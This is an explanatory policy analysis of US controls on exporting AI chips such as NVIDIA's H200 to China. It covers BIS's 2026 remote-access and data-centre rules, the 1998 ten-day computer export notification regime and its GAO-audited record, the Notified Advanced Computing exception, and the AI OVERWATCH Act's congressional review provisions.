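The US and China totals both cover the type of chip in the application, and the US total runs from the first commercial shipment to the application date. For a single chip model, counting TPP gives the same answer as counting chips. If a maker had shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, up to 500,000 could go to China, enough for a hundred orders of 5,000.

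A chip designed for China and never sold in the United States would have a cap of zero, which discourages makers from designing another chip just under the performance limits. The US total is cumulative, so past American purchases of a chip still allow sales to China after American buyers move to a newer model. Whether the cap limits sales depends on how Chinese demand compares with several years of US sales.

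The US total is hard to check because it includes only chips for use in the United States, and NVIDIA's published accounts don't show where its chips are used. A server maker applying for its own licence would know even less, because it would need its competitors' H200 sales figures. BIS could ask NVIDIA for its sales records, but some of the chips will have reached their users through distributors and server makers.

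#### Who will use the chips remotely

The exporter must list every intended remote user that is in, or has its ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, that could be nearly all its customers. The exporter has to get the names from the buyer, which gains nothing by naming a customer that BIS might reject. BIS can check the listed names against its blacklists, but that won't reveal customers the buyer left out. The rule also sets no schedule for updating the list, although cloud customers change every month.

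If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its tenants may let military or blacklisted users remotely access algorithms trained on the chips. They also need BIS authorisation to transfer a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to users not named in the application. Read literally, this would prevent a tenant from publishing a model trained on the chips for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do with their models. The restriction would not apply to a company that trains on its own H200s and rents none of them out. Weights are computer files, so copying them leaves no customs record.

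BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, too little time to collect a cloud company's customer list, let alone check it. The rule commits BIS to routinely confirming the relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but doesn't specify how many applications BIS will check or how closely.

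### Monthly reports on five countries

The January certificates concern a particular sale. The rule on remote access also creates duties that continue after delivery. It took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published it.

BIS reviews licence applications case by case for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It considers the effect on US national security, the quality of the country's export controls and how well the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

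US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier reports the shipments. According to the National Law Review, the report is due on the first business day of the month after the transaction. It must identify:

- the parties and their ultimate parent companies;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product, its export-control classification and its TPP;
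- the quantity and the date of the transaction.

BIS receives this report after the sale. If a server maker delivers 5,000 H200s to an American company's data centre in Malaysia on 2 December 2026, its report is due on 4 January 2027. By then the chips could have been running for a month. BIS can add up the reports and look for a company that is buying more than its business seems to need. But the reports don't have to state how much computing power each tenant rents, which is the figure the rule's 12 million TPP threshold depends on.

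That threshold still applies to US-headquartered operators. WilmerHale notes that the data-centre control has no exception for them. An American operator in Malaysia can therefore qualify for the reporting exemption and still need a licence because of its Chinese tenants.

### Questions about the customer's customers

The data-centre control applies when an exporter has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a site that serves Chinese or other covered companies above the threshold. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this is so. Sellers might therefore prefer not to ask, but under the November rule, they are expected to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether those checks look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited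 use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

In the earlier example of 5,000 H200s, the official ran out of time to trace the owners of four holding companies. Under the November rule, the server maker has to ask about ownership before it ships. If the operator can't say who owns the four companies, the maker must find out, apply for a licence or give up the sale. The outcome no longer depends on whether BIS has enough staff to read every order.

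The weakness is that the server maker judges whether the operator's answers are good enough, and it wants the sale to go through. It must be able to show the answers to BIS, but the diligence rule doesn't require it to file them with each shipment. A careful maker may lose the order to one that asks fewer questions. Enforcement matters because a maker's main reason to be strict is the risk that BIS will later examine its records.

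The questions also extend to the clients of the operator's tenants. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the control can cover a tenant from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them or merely provides models to one. A French AI company with Chinese clients could therefore create a problem for the data centre it rents from, which may have no contractual right to ask about those clients. Katten recommends that data centres include this right in their contracts, along with powers to audit a customer, suspend its service and end the contract.

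Exclusions have their own declaration requirements. To use the exclusion for commercial recommender systems, a supplier must file the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. The Bureau of Industry and Security has put reporting instructions for exclusions on its website and warns that they may change. Katten advises suppliers to confirm that the recommender exclusion is available. According to the rule's introduction, operators that already serve recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

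### Chips already installed

Unlike most export controls, the November rule also covers chips that do not move. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same building with the same operator. If a German data centre rents 700 H200s to Chinese companies and one of them takes another 58, the total of 758 chips passes 12 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

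No shipment or customs form records this change, and the operator's billing system may be the only evidence of it. A supplier that ships without a licence must therefore tell the recipient in writing that a later change of this kind needs BIS's authorisation. The notice makes it difficult for an operator to claim it didn't know the rule, but it doesn't alert BIS when a tenant expands, so BIS depends on the operator to apply.

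Operators that served covered companies before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue serving them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that filing an application by then is not enough. If an operator applied on 1 December and BIS had not decided by the deadline, 78 days later, the operator would have to stop serving those companies until it received a licence.

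The consequences of missing the deadline are less clear. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the rule, an operator that does so may "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year, but much less serious for an operator with a full data hall and no plans to expand. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. The rule also does not define the "significant" computing power that triggers the deadline, although BIS seems to have the 12 million TPP threshold in mind.

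BIS's authority over rentals is in dispute. The agency concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was outside its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). According to WilmerHale, BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended the agency's powers to remote access. Congress has not passed it. The argument for the rule is that it regulates chips, which BIS clearly may control, and treats a remote customer's use of them as part of what happens to them after export. A court may have to decide whether that argument is enough to give BIS authority over rentals.

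BIS also now says that its 50 percent test, for data centres where a Chinese company is the main remote user, has applied since October 2023. It has told companies that broke this requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, a written account of their own violation. A company that discloses may be treated more leniently, but it would be admitting to sales that its lawyers could reasonably have considered legal under BIS's earlier opinions. If it does not disclose, BIS may still learn of the arrangement from the licence application that the data centre must file to keep serving the same tenant.

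## Objection by government agencies within a fixed period

Under the November 2026 rule, the seller decides whether its customer's answers are good enough. The United States tried a similar arrangement for powerful computers in 1996. Less than two years later, Congress replaced it with a rule that gave government agencies ten days to object to a sale. Auditors examined more than a year of results under the ten-day rule, so its record is unusually detailed.

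### The sales that led to the law

In 1996 the executive branch dropped the licence requirement for most computers going to civilian users abroad, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The new policy sorted countries into four tiers of rising concern. In the third tier, the 50 or so countries that the notification rule later covered, exporters needed a licence to send computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military users or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users. Between those two levels, the need for a licence depended on whether the user was military or civilian, and the exporter alone made that judgement.

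In 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without export licences. Congress worried that exporters might not know what their customers did. Computer companies had no intelligence services, and government agencies could not use theirs to check buyers because nobody told them about sales in advance.

The defence authorisation act of November 1997 required exporters to notify government agencies of planned exports. Under its text in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State could each object, as could the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), then a separate body. If any of them objected in writing, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The law didn't list acceptable grounds for an objection.

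### Ten days, step by step

The Commerce Department put the procedure into effect on 3 February 1998, with a rule in the Federal Register (1998). It worked as follows:

1. The exporter filled in the ordinary licence application form and marked it "other". Commerce estimated that this took 52.5 minutes. An exporter that already knew of a military or weapons use could not file a notice and had to apply for a licence.
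2. Commerce registered the notice once the form was complete, which started the ten-day clock, and sent it to the other agencies within 24 hours.
3. The agencies had nine calendar days to reply, or between five and seven working days.
4. If nobody objected, the exporter could ship on the eleventh day. If any agency objected, the notice became a licence application with a new number, and Commerce could ask the exporter for more information.

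In ordinary licensing, a request for information could pause the deadline, but nothing could pause the nine-day objection period. An agency didn't have to prove anything in that time, because an objection only sent the sale to a longer review. If no agency objected, the sale was authorised, but that did not mean the agencies had vouched for the buyer. An exporter that knew of a prohibited use still needed a licence.

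### What happened to 938 notices

Between 3 February 1998 and 19 March 1999, the government reviewed 938 notices, about 16 a week. GAO traced what became of them.

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No objection, sale could go ahead | 828 | 88.3% |
| Incomplete, sent back to the exporter | 9 | 1.0% |
| Objection, licence approved | 16 | 1.7% |
| Objection, licence denied | 6 | 0.6% |
| Objection, application returned without action | 79 | 8.4% |

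Agencies objected to 101 notices, or about one in nine. Exporters filed notices only for buyers they believed to be civilian, so each objection meant the government doubted the exporter's judgement. Under the 1996 policy, exporters could have made all 101 sales on their own judgement.

Of the 101 sales that drew an objection, 85 (84 percent) ended without a licence, six because the application was denied and 79 because it was returned. These 85 made up 9 percent of all notified sales. The denials alone understate the procedure's effect because, as GAO points out, returning an application in effect blocked the export. The agencies had already decided that these sales needed a licence, and the exporters didn't have one.

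Exporters and customers were also responsible for some of the 85 failed sales. Some applications lapsed because the exporter did not supply further details within 30 days, typically about the end user, remote users, or the company that would install or service the machine. In other cases the exporter asked for the application back because the customer had cancelled the order or changed the computer's specification or purpose.

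Many licence applications that did not begin with a notice also ended without a licence. From January 1998 to March 1999, exporters sent Commerce 146 such applications. Commerce approved 53 (36 percent), denied 9 and returned 84 (58 percent) without action. Some of the 79 sales would therefore probably have failed under any licensing system. Still, sales that began with a notice and drew an objection received a licence only 16 percent of the time, less than half as often as direct applications.

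The rate of objection varied widely by country:

| Destination | Notices | Objections | Rate | Licences approved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 59 | 12% | 9 |
| Israel | 95 | 10 | 11% | 0 |
| Russia | 94 | 3 | 3% | 0 |
| India | 39 | 21 | 54% | 6 |
| All others | 207 | 8 | 4% | 1 |

Sales to Russian laboratories had helped prompt the law, yet agencies objected to only three notices for Russia. Sellers may have become more careful and applied directly for licences in doubtful Russian cases, which would have left few for the agencies to object to. They sent Commerce 31 direct licence applications for Russia, equal to a third of the number of Russian notices, and 37 for China, equal to about 7 percent of the number of Chinese notices.

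### Who objected, and why

ACDA objected 59 times, the Defense Department 55, the State Department 14, Commerce 3 and the Energy Department never. These 131 objections were to 101 notices, so at least 71 notices drew exactly one objection. A rule that required two agencies to object might have released most of these sales.

The counts are an imperfect measure of what each agency thought because, according to Commerce, agencies often didn't object once another had done so. Energy may have had zero objections because it had no concerns, because other agencies had already objected, or because nobody there looked closely. Some of the 828 sales that went ahead had satisfied a careful reviewer, but others may have gone ahead only because the deadline passed. Since the rule treats silence as consent, there is no record of which sales were carefully reviewed.

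Most objections concerned buyers that might have been involved in military or weapons work. Of ACDA's 59 objections, 39 were to sales to China, and 29 of those involved telecommunications users. ACDA officials said these users had close ties to the Chinese military, which could use the computers to improve its command and control. The Defense Department had similar worries about other civilian bodies in China.

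India's high rate was mostly due to sanctions that the United States imposed after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Agencies had also objected to sales to India before the sanctions, because they feared that research institutes and government bodies would use the computers for missiles or nuclear weapons.

The National Security Council had told agencies to state whether a sale risked diversion to a military or weapons use. The State Department also objected to three sales on human rights and foreign policy grounds, two to Chinese public security bodies and one through an intermediary in Serbia. State officials argued that the guidance didn't rule out other reasons, and Commerce disagreed. If a rule for AI chips doesn't specify the grounds for objection, agencies could have the same dispute over sales to a foreign police force.

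Commerce approved 16 licences after objections, all with the same conditions. Nobody could transfer the computer without Commerce's consent, the user had to follow a security plan, and the exporter had to verify delivery and installation.

### Buyers who had been supplied before

The best evidence that the procedure changed who got computers is GAO's comparison of the notices that drew objections with unlicensed exports from January 1996 to September 1997. Nine of the proposed sales were to buyers that had received computers without a licence in that period. Four were in China, four in India and one in Israel. The objections to the Chinese sales concerned telecommunications users and universities that might pass the computers to military or weapons programmes, and the objection to the Israeli sale concerned a university with possible links to such work. Commerce approved a licence for one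 of the nine sales and returned the other eight applications.

Commerce replied that nine cases were only 2.61 percent of the earlier exports made without a licence, which implies a total of about 345. GAO conceded that the proportion was small but took the nine cases as proof that notification could identify suspect users. The percentage is a poor measure of that, because a buyer that didn't order again after February 1998 could not have drawn an objection. The fair comparison is with the number of earlier buyers that did order again, which neither side gave.

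The nine cases are also weaker evidence because agencies based the four Indian objections on the sanctions, which might have stopped those sales anyway. And when an agency objected to a second computer, the buyer still had the first.

Some buyers still got a computer because the exporter cancelled the licence application and supplied a machine below 2,000 MTOPS, which required neither notice nor licence. GAO doesn't give a number for these substitutions. Commerce had no system for tracking whether exporters later resubmitted returned applications. It relied on exporters or on the memory of its licensing officers, one of whom recalled very few resubmissions. The 85 sales were therefore blocked in the form first declared, and the number of buyers that went without a computer must be lower.

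### The current procedure for AI chips

Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), the exception for certain chip exports to China and other arms-embargoed countries, is the closest current counterpart. It also covers companies based in those countries when they buy through operations elsewhere. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, in the November 2024 version, admits two kinds of chip:

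- data-centre chips in the lower of the two controlled classes, and
- chips in the higher class, if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

A powerful graphics card for video games can therefore qualify. An H200 does not qualify because it is a data-centre chip in the higher class, so a Chinese buyer's order for 5,000 H200s would need a licence from the start.

The second category depends partly on how a company advertises its product, but a buyer can install a gaming card in a server however it is advertised. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* notes that BIS corrected the regulation in 2024 but still didn't explain what "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" means.

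An exporter files its notice through the online licence application system and enters "NAC" as the special purpose. BIS's instruction page, *License exceptions*, allows one end user and one consignee (the party that receives the goods) per notice, and no distributors. BIS returns notices that name more than one of either. The ban on distributors addresses a known problem, since Commerce inspectors in the 1990s found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. A notice can cover up to six items, though BIS recommends one model at a time. The exporter also needs a written purchase order before each shipment.

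The regulation doesn't require BIS to give a reason if it objects within the 25 days. In 1998 the notice became the licence application after an objection, but an exporter that fails under NAC has to apply for a licence separately.

Under NAC, BIS reviews the first Chinese user before delivery, but it may never learn about a second. A companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), lets the owner transfer the same kinds of chip to someone else within China without notifying BIS. The transfer requires a purchase order, and the new user must not be one that other rules prohibit, such as a blacklisted company.

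#### After the November 2026 rule

The NAC licence exception appears to remain in force after the November 2026 rule. Holland & Knight list the two licence exceptions that BIS removed along with the AI Diffusion Rule, the small-order allowance and the exception for companies in partner countries, and NAC is not among them. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule restores the earlier licence requirements for arms-embargoed countries, so exporters would still want NAC for some sales.

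However, BIS may have returned exporters to the older form of the notice by rescinding the Diffusion Rule. That rule had revised NAC, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* reported, and one of its additions was a requirement to state memory bandwidth.

### How the two procedures compare

| | Computers, from 1998 | NAC |
|---|---|---|
| If the agency stays silent | The sale is lawful after ten days | The exporter has no confirmation number and can't properly ship |
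| Who can demand a licence | Any of five agencies | BIS |
| Review period | 10 calendar days | 25 calendar days |
| Required reports | Annual list of exports for Congress | None in the regulation |

The first difference is the source of the exporter's right to ship. In 1998 the statute itself authorised the sale if ten days passed without an objection. Commerce promised to send a confirmation on day 11, but the exporter's right didn't depend on it. Under NAC the right comes from BIS's confirmation, so an exporter that hears nothing has no legal right to ship.

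The number of agencies that can object may matter more than the extra fifteen days. Agencies other than Commerce raised 128 of the 131 objections to computer sales. Under NAC, the decision belongs to BIS, which is part of Commerce. National Law Review describes the decision under the 2023 rule as one for the US government, so other agencies may well have a say in practice. But the regulation doesn't let any of them send a sale to full review on its own, as ACDA did 59 times. ACDA merged into the State Department on 31 March 1999, twelve days after the period the auditors studied.

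Outsiders also know much less about NAC. The 1997 act required Commerce to send Congress a yearly list of the covered exports, with the destination, date, intended user and intended use of each. That list omitted the objections, but auditors could get them from Commerce's database. For NAC, neither the regulation nor BIS's instructions give the number of notices or refusals. The government could at least count the shipments, because *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C67 ((NAC) (Notification required)) and C68 (NAC)* (2024), a bulletin for exporters, created a separate code for exports made after a NAC notice. The code would not cover sales that BIS refused or that exporters dropped while waiting.

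### Too slow for sellers, too fast for reviewers

For exporters, the main drawback of a review period is that it delays every notified sale, including those that draw no objection (88 percent in 1998 and 1999). SIA (2024), the trade association for US chip makers, told BIS that overseas markets account for more than 80 percent of US semiconductor sales and that this income pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. If a foreign rival can deliver without waiting for approval, an American company may lose the order over a delay of even a few weeks.

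The paperwork was light, at about 820 hours for all 938 notices by Commerce's estimate of 52.5 minutes per form. The review period can also run while the factory fills the order, and one NAC notice can cover many shipments to the same user. Uncertainty is a harder problem. An exporter can plan around ten or 25 days, but once an agency objected to a computer sale, the exporter faced a review of unknown length, and some customers cancelled. Five out of six of these reviews ended without a licence.

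Those concerned with security complain that ten days is too short. Reviewers had at most seven working days to find out who a foreign buyer was, so a front company that no agency had heard of would probably have passed. In the Defense Department, an official at assistant secretary level also had to issue the objection. Congress apparently saw the difficulty, since it instructed the department in the U.S. Code to organise its procedures to "maximize the ability" to object in time.

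Defenders of the short period can reply that an agency with an unanswered question could object on day nine and continue its enquiries during the licence review. The 101 objections show that agencies could use the power when notices arrived at a rate of 16 a week, but not how many of the other 828 sales agencies would have objected to after a month of enquiries.

NAC's 25 days allow more checking, but would still have been too short in the earlier example of 5,000 H200s, where the ownership records arrived on day 45. Neither procedure lets the agency pause the period while the seller answers a question, so a reviewer who is still waiting for an answer on the last day has to clear the sale or demand a licence. A right to pause would help more than a few extra days, and it would spare sellers some objections that an agency makes only to gain time.

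## Review and veto by a legislature

The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in early December 2026, would have legislators check the government's judgement, whereas the 1998 computer rule and NAC have government agencies check a private exporter's. The Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees before it licensed the export of an AI chip to China. Only some versions of the bill also create a procedure for Congress to block the licence.

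Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) ten days after President Trump announced the H200 sales. Four months later, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, led a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

### Which chips, buyers and orders

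Both texts cover data-centre chips that reach either the performance limits BIS set in 2023 or a new memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 limits, but the bill would cover it because it has nearly three times that bandwidth.

The countries are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The House text adds Venezuela by name, while the Senate text lets the Secretary of State add other countries under a US arms embargo. A buyer in any location is covered if its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of these countries, as with a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

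Neither text sets a minimum order size, so a licence for one server would go to the committees just as a licence for 5,000 H200s would. Commerce could not combine sales under a general licence. BIS expected its January 2026 rule on H200s to add about 100 applications a year. If it approved them all, the committees would receive about two notices a week.

### What Commerce would have to certify

At least 30 days before approving a licence, Commerce would send the committees the application, with the quantity, the end user and the licence conditions. In the Senate text, the period is 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer recess. Commerce would also have to certify that:

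- it has verifiable and enforceable means of ensuring that the end user "has not, does not, and will not" support the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly;
- the sale will not harm the US defence industry, including the supply of chips and memory to American buyers;
- the sale will not reduce the US lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power;
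- the sale will not harm US national security.

In January's rule the exporter vouches for its customer. Here a government department would do so, and would have to attach its analysis.

Some of these statements are almost impossible to make if read literally, because any chip sent to China slightly narrows the US lead in installed computing power. Commerce would presumably answer that 5,000 chips are too few to matter, but it could repeat that argument for every order. The House text was even stricter on supply. It would have required Commerce to certify that there was enough of every major component, including memory, to meet all American demand, which Commerce could not honestly do in a shortage.

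The bill would also cancel existing licences for these chips and buyers. Commerce would have to refuse all new applications until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy on AI competition with China. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy and does not require Congress to approve it, so the administration could end the freeze by submitting the strategy and waiting 14 days.

### Banned chips and trusted companies

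The Senate text bans sales of the most capable chips to these countries outright. The ban covers any chip with a TPP of at least 21,000, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The chips that the January rule opened to China fall narrowly outside the ban. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, and the H200's density is about 19.4 (15,832 divided by 814 square millimetres). NVIDIA's Blackwell chips far exceed the limits.

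Under a second test, the ban covers chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 if they merely reach BIS's 2023 performance limits. Khawam's conclusion that makers could no longer design chips around the rules is right for processing power but not for memory, because this test omits the bandwidth limit. A new chip with the same TPP and density as the H20 would escape the ban however much memory bandwidth it had, though it would still need a licence and notice to Congress.

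The bill loosens the rules for sales elsewhere. A "trusted United States person", in practice a large American cloud company, could send chips to most countries without the licences that two of the main chip controls require, as long as it or a subsidiary kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards and pass yearly audits or attestations. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of it, and it would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

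A company can keep ownership of a chip and still rent it to a Chinese customer. The Senate text requires trusted companies to check their customers, which the House text did not. The White House later added provisions on Chinese access to US chips through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

### From a veto to a notice

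The versions differ most on what Congress can do during the 30 days.

| Version | Procedure for Congress to block a licence | Ban on the most capable chips |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | Joint resolution, with fast-track votes | No |
| House committee text, January 2026 | Joint resolution | Yes |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | None | Yes |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Joint resolution, without fast-track votes | Yes |
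| Senate defence bill version, July 2026 | None in the sponsor's summary | Yes, for 18 months |

A joint resolution of disapproval is an act of Congress that blocks a notified transaction. The Senate bill does not provide for one. Commerce must notify the committees and wait before it may issue the licence. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against the sale, but the bill would not give that law a special route to a vote. Under the definitions used so far, the House bill is a notification rule with a right to object, and the Senate bill combines a ban with a waiting period.

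The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. In June, Mast tried to add a revised text to the annual defence authorisation bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the bill had no comparable chip provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

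The act had a better route through the Senate. On 14 July Banks announced that it was in the Senate's defence bill. A news item that his office reposted, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), placed it in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that leaders put together before debate. Negotiators had cut the ban on the most capable chips from two years to 18 months. The sponsor's summary, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), lists certifications to Congress on US supply, existing end-user controls and unauthorised remote access, but no power for Congress to stop a licence. The certifications are close to those exporters already make under the January rule.

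On 4 December Eastland reported for Bloomberg that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the act in the final defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent they needed, had agreed the day before. People familiar with the talks described the changes as minimal. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so it was not publicly known whether they had restored the procedure for blocking a licence.

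The act had not become law by 5 December 2026. Congress had yet to pass the defence bill, and members were arguing over its provisions on military cooperation with Israel, Yeni Şafak reported that weekend in *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century, so the chip provisions have a good chance of becoming law. President Trump might veto them as a separate bill, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects him to sign a defence bill that contains them because he wants the military spending too much to refuse, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

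### The votes needed to stop one sale

Attaching the act to a defence bill helps it become law. A later resolution against a particular licence would go to the president by itself, without that protection.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overrule the executive only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress therefore cannot give a committee the power to block a sale. A resolution blocking a sale needs a majority in each house, which is 218 of 435 representatives and 51 of 100 senators if everyone votes. If the president vetoes it, an override needs two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a president with the support of 34 senators can let any sale proceed.

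Under the House texts, Congress would have to pass the resolution and override any veto before day 30 after the committees received the notice, because the resolution must be enacted by then, not just passed. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. To leave even a day for the override, both houses would have to pass the resolution by about day 17.

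The first House bill dealt with part of this problem by borrowing the fast-track procedure for arms sales, which limits debate in the Senate. Mast's June amendment omits that procedure, so opponents in the Senate could keep debate open unless 60 senators voted to end it. The defence bill itself fell short of 60 votes on 14 July, when senators voted 50 to 46 in favour of beginning debate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

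In summer, the amendment doubles the notice period to 60 days but leaves the deadline for a resolution at 30 days. The extra month delays the exporter without giving Congress more time to block the sale.

### Fifty years of arms-sale notices

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) presents the bill as an extension of the review that Congress has applied to foreign arms sales since 1976. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the administration notifies Congress 30 days before it approves a major sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block the sale by joint resolution.

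By Khawam's count, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale. The closest attempt came in 1986, when both houses passed a resolution against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia and President Reagan vetoed it. The Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of two thirds. In 2019 the Trump administration used an emergency waiver to bypass the review for sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both houses passed three resolutions against the sales, and Trump vetoed all three. The Senate's override attempts won only slightly more than half of the votes cast, and the sales went ahead.

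Members of Congress have had more influence through informal holds, which they place before the formal notice. The State Department usually begins confidential consultation 20 to 40 days before that notice, depending on the weapon and the destination, and committee staff use the time to request classified briefings and examine the buyer. If the chair or the senior opposition member places a hold, the two sides negotiate. One legislator can therefore delay a sale that it would take 290 representatives and 67 senators to block.

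A hold has no legal force, however. In February 2025 the administration formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a hold, and members could respond only with another joint resolution. The practice lasts because administrations usually want to avoid a public quarrel over a sale to a friendly government and fear that Congress will tighten the law. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, doubts that it would carry over to chips, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that disagrees with the bill's purpose. Without informal talks, Congress would have to judge each complex sale in 30 days.

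The arms record suggests that formal vetoes would be extremely rare under the House version. Some sales might be reduced or dropped beforehand, but only under an administration that cared about the committees' goodwill.

### If silence meant refusal

A separate bill, the No Advanced Chips for the CCP (Chinese Communist Party) Act, would reverse the default by blocking a sale unless Congress voted to approve it.

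If approval took the form of a law, a president who favoured a sale would need 218 representatives and 51 senators instead of 34 senators. Either house could stop the sale by not voting, even if the only reason was a crowded calendar. At a hundred applications a year, Congress could hardly vote on each one, so the rule would be almost a ban with occasional exceptions. It would limit purchases, but it would block harmless orders that Congress had no time to consider along with those it had examined and rejected.

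### Would review by Congress do any good?

The first argument for review is that the committees would see the buyer, the quantity and the government's reasoning before the chips left. Khawam argues that notice of arms sales has also let journalists and citizens debate decisions that officials might otherwise have settled in private. Fewer people might see the documents for chip sales, since the bill requires them to be sent to two committees but not published. Mast's June amendment would limit the licensing details in a resolution to the chips, their quantity and the end user.

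Supporters also expect officials to drop sales they would be embarrassed to defend. Tencent, a likely buyer of H200s, is on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, and a Commerce official would find it hard to certify that it has never helped China's military, even indirectly. The certificate would restrain such sales even without a congressional veto. But the same administration that wants the sale writes the certificate, and the Senate bill gives nobody outside the executive branch the power to reject it. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, point out that Chinese buyers could redirect chips once they were in the country. Commerce would therefore be certifying something it could not readily observe.

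Notice may also strengthen Congress in negotiations. After the 2019 sales, members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency waiver, which gave later administrations a reason to use it sparingly. The AI OVERWATCH texts contain no such waiver for chips. Threatening new legislation is less effective when the president can veto that legislation too, although the defence bill shows a way round this.

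Exporters object to the delay, because a Chinese customer would wait 30 or 60 days after Commerce had finished its own review. Existing licences would also lapse. One answer is that the wait has a fixed length, can overlap with manufacturing, and applies only to buyers from a few countries, while trusted American companies would get their chips to other places faster than now. The loss of existing licences is harder to defend on these grounds, because the freeze that follows has no fixed end.

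A second objection is that Congress would turn sales into party politics. The conservative activist Laura Loomer warned that if Democrats won the House, their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, could "greenlight" sales to China or delay Trump's restrictions, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Mast replied that this was not a serious argument. The bill's text supports him, because Congress could block a licence that Commerce wanted to grant but could not overturn a refusal, which needs no notice. A change of party would also matter little to formal vetoes, since two thirds of both houses would still have to agree.

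David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a different complaint, that the bill would take authority away from the president. The bill would do that, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports because Congress delegated that power to them. Whether Congress should take back some of that power is a policy question.

The hardest dispute is over what Chinese customers would do instead of buying American chips. NVIDIA and AMD argue that overly broad limits would push China to develop its own chips faster, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, would gain a protected home market where it could grow and improve its products. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate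 to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the restrictions.

Supporters of the bill answer that China cannot yet make enough chips to replace American ones. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, cites an estimate by the former US official Chris McGuire that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. On that estimate, Chinese developers who lost the H200s would have less computing power for several years, even if Huawei gained in the long run.

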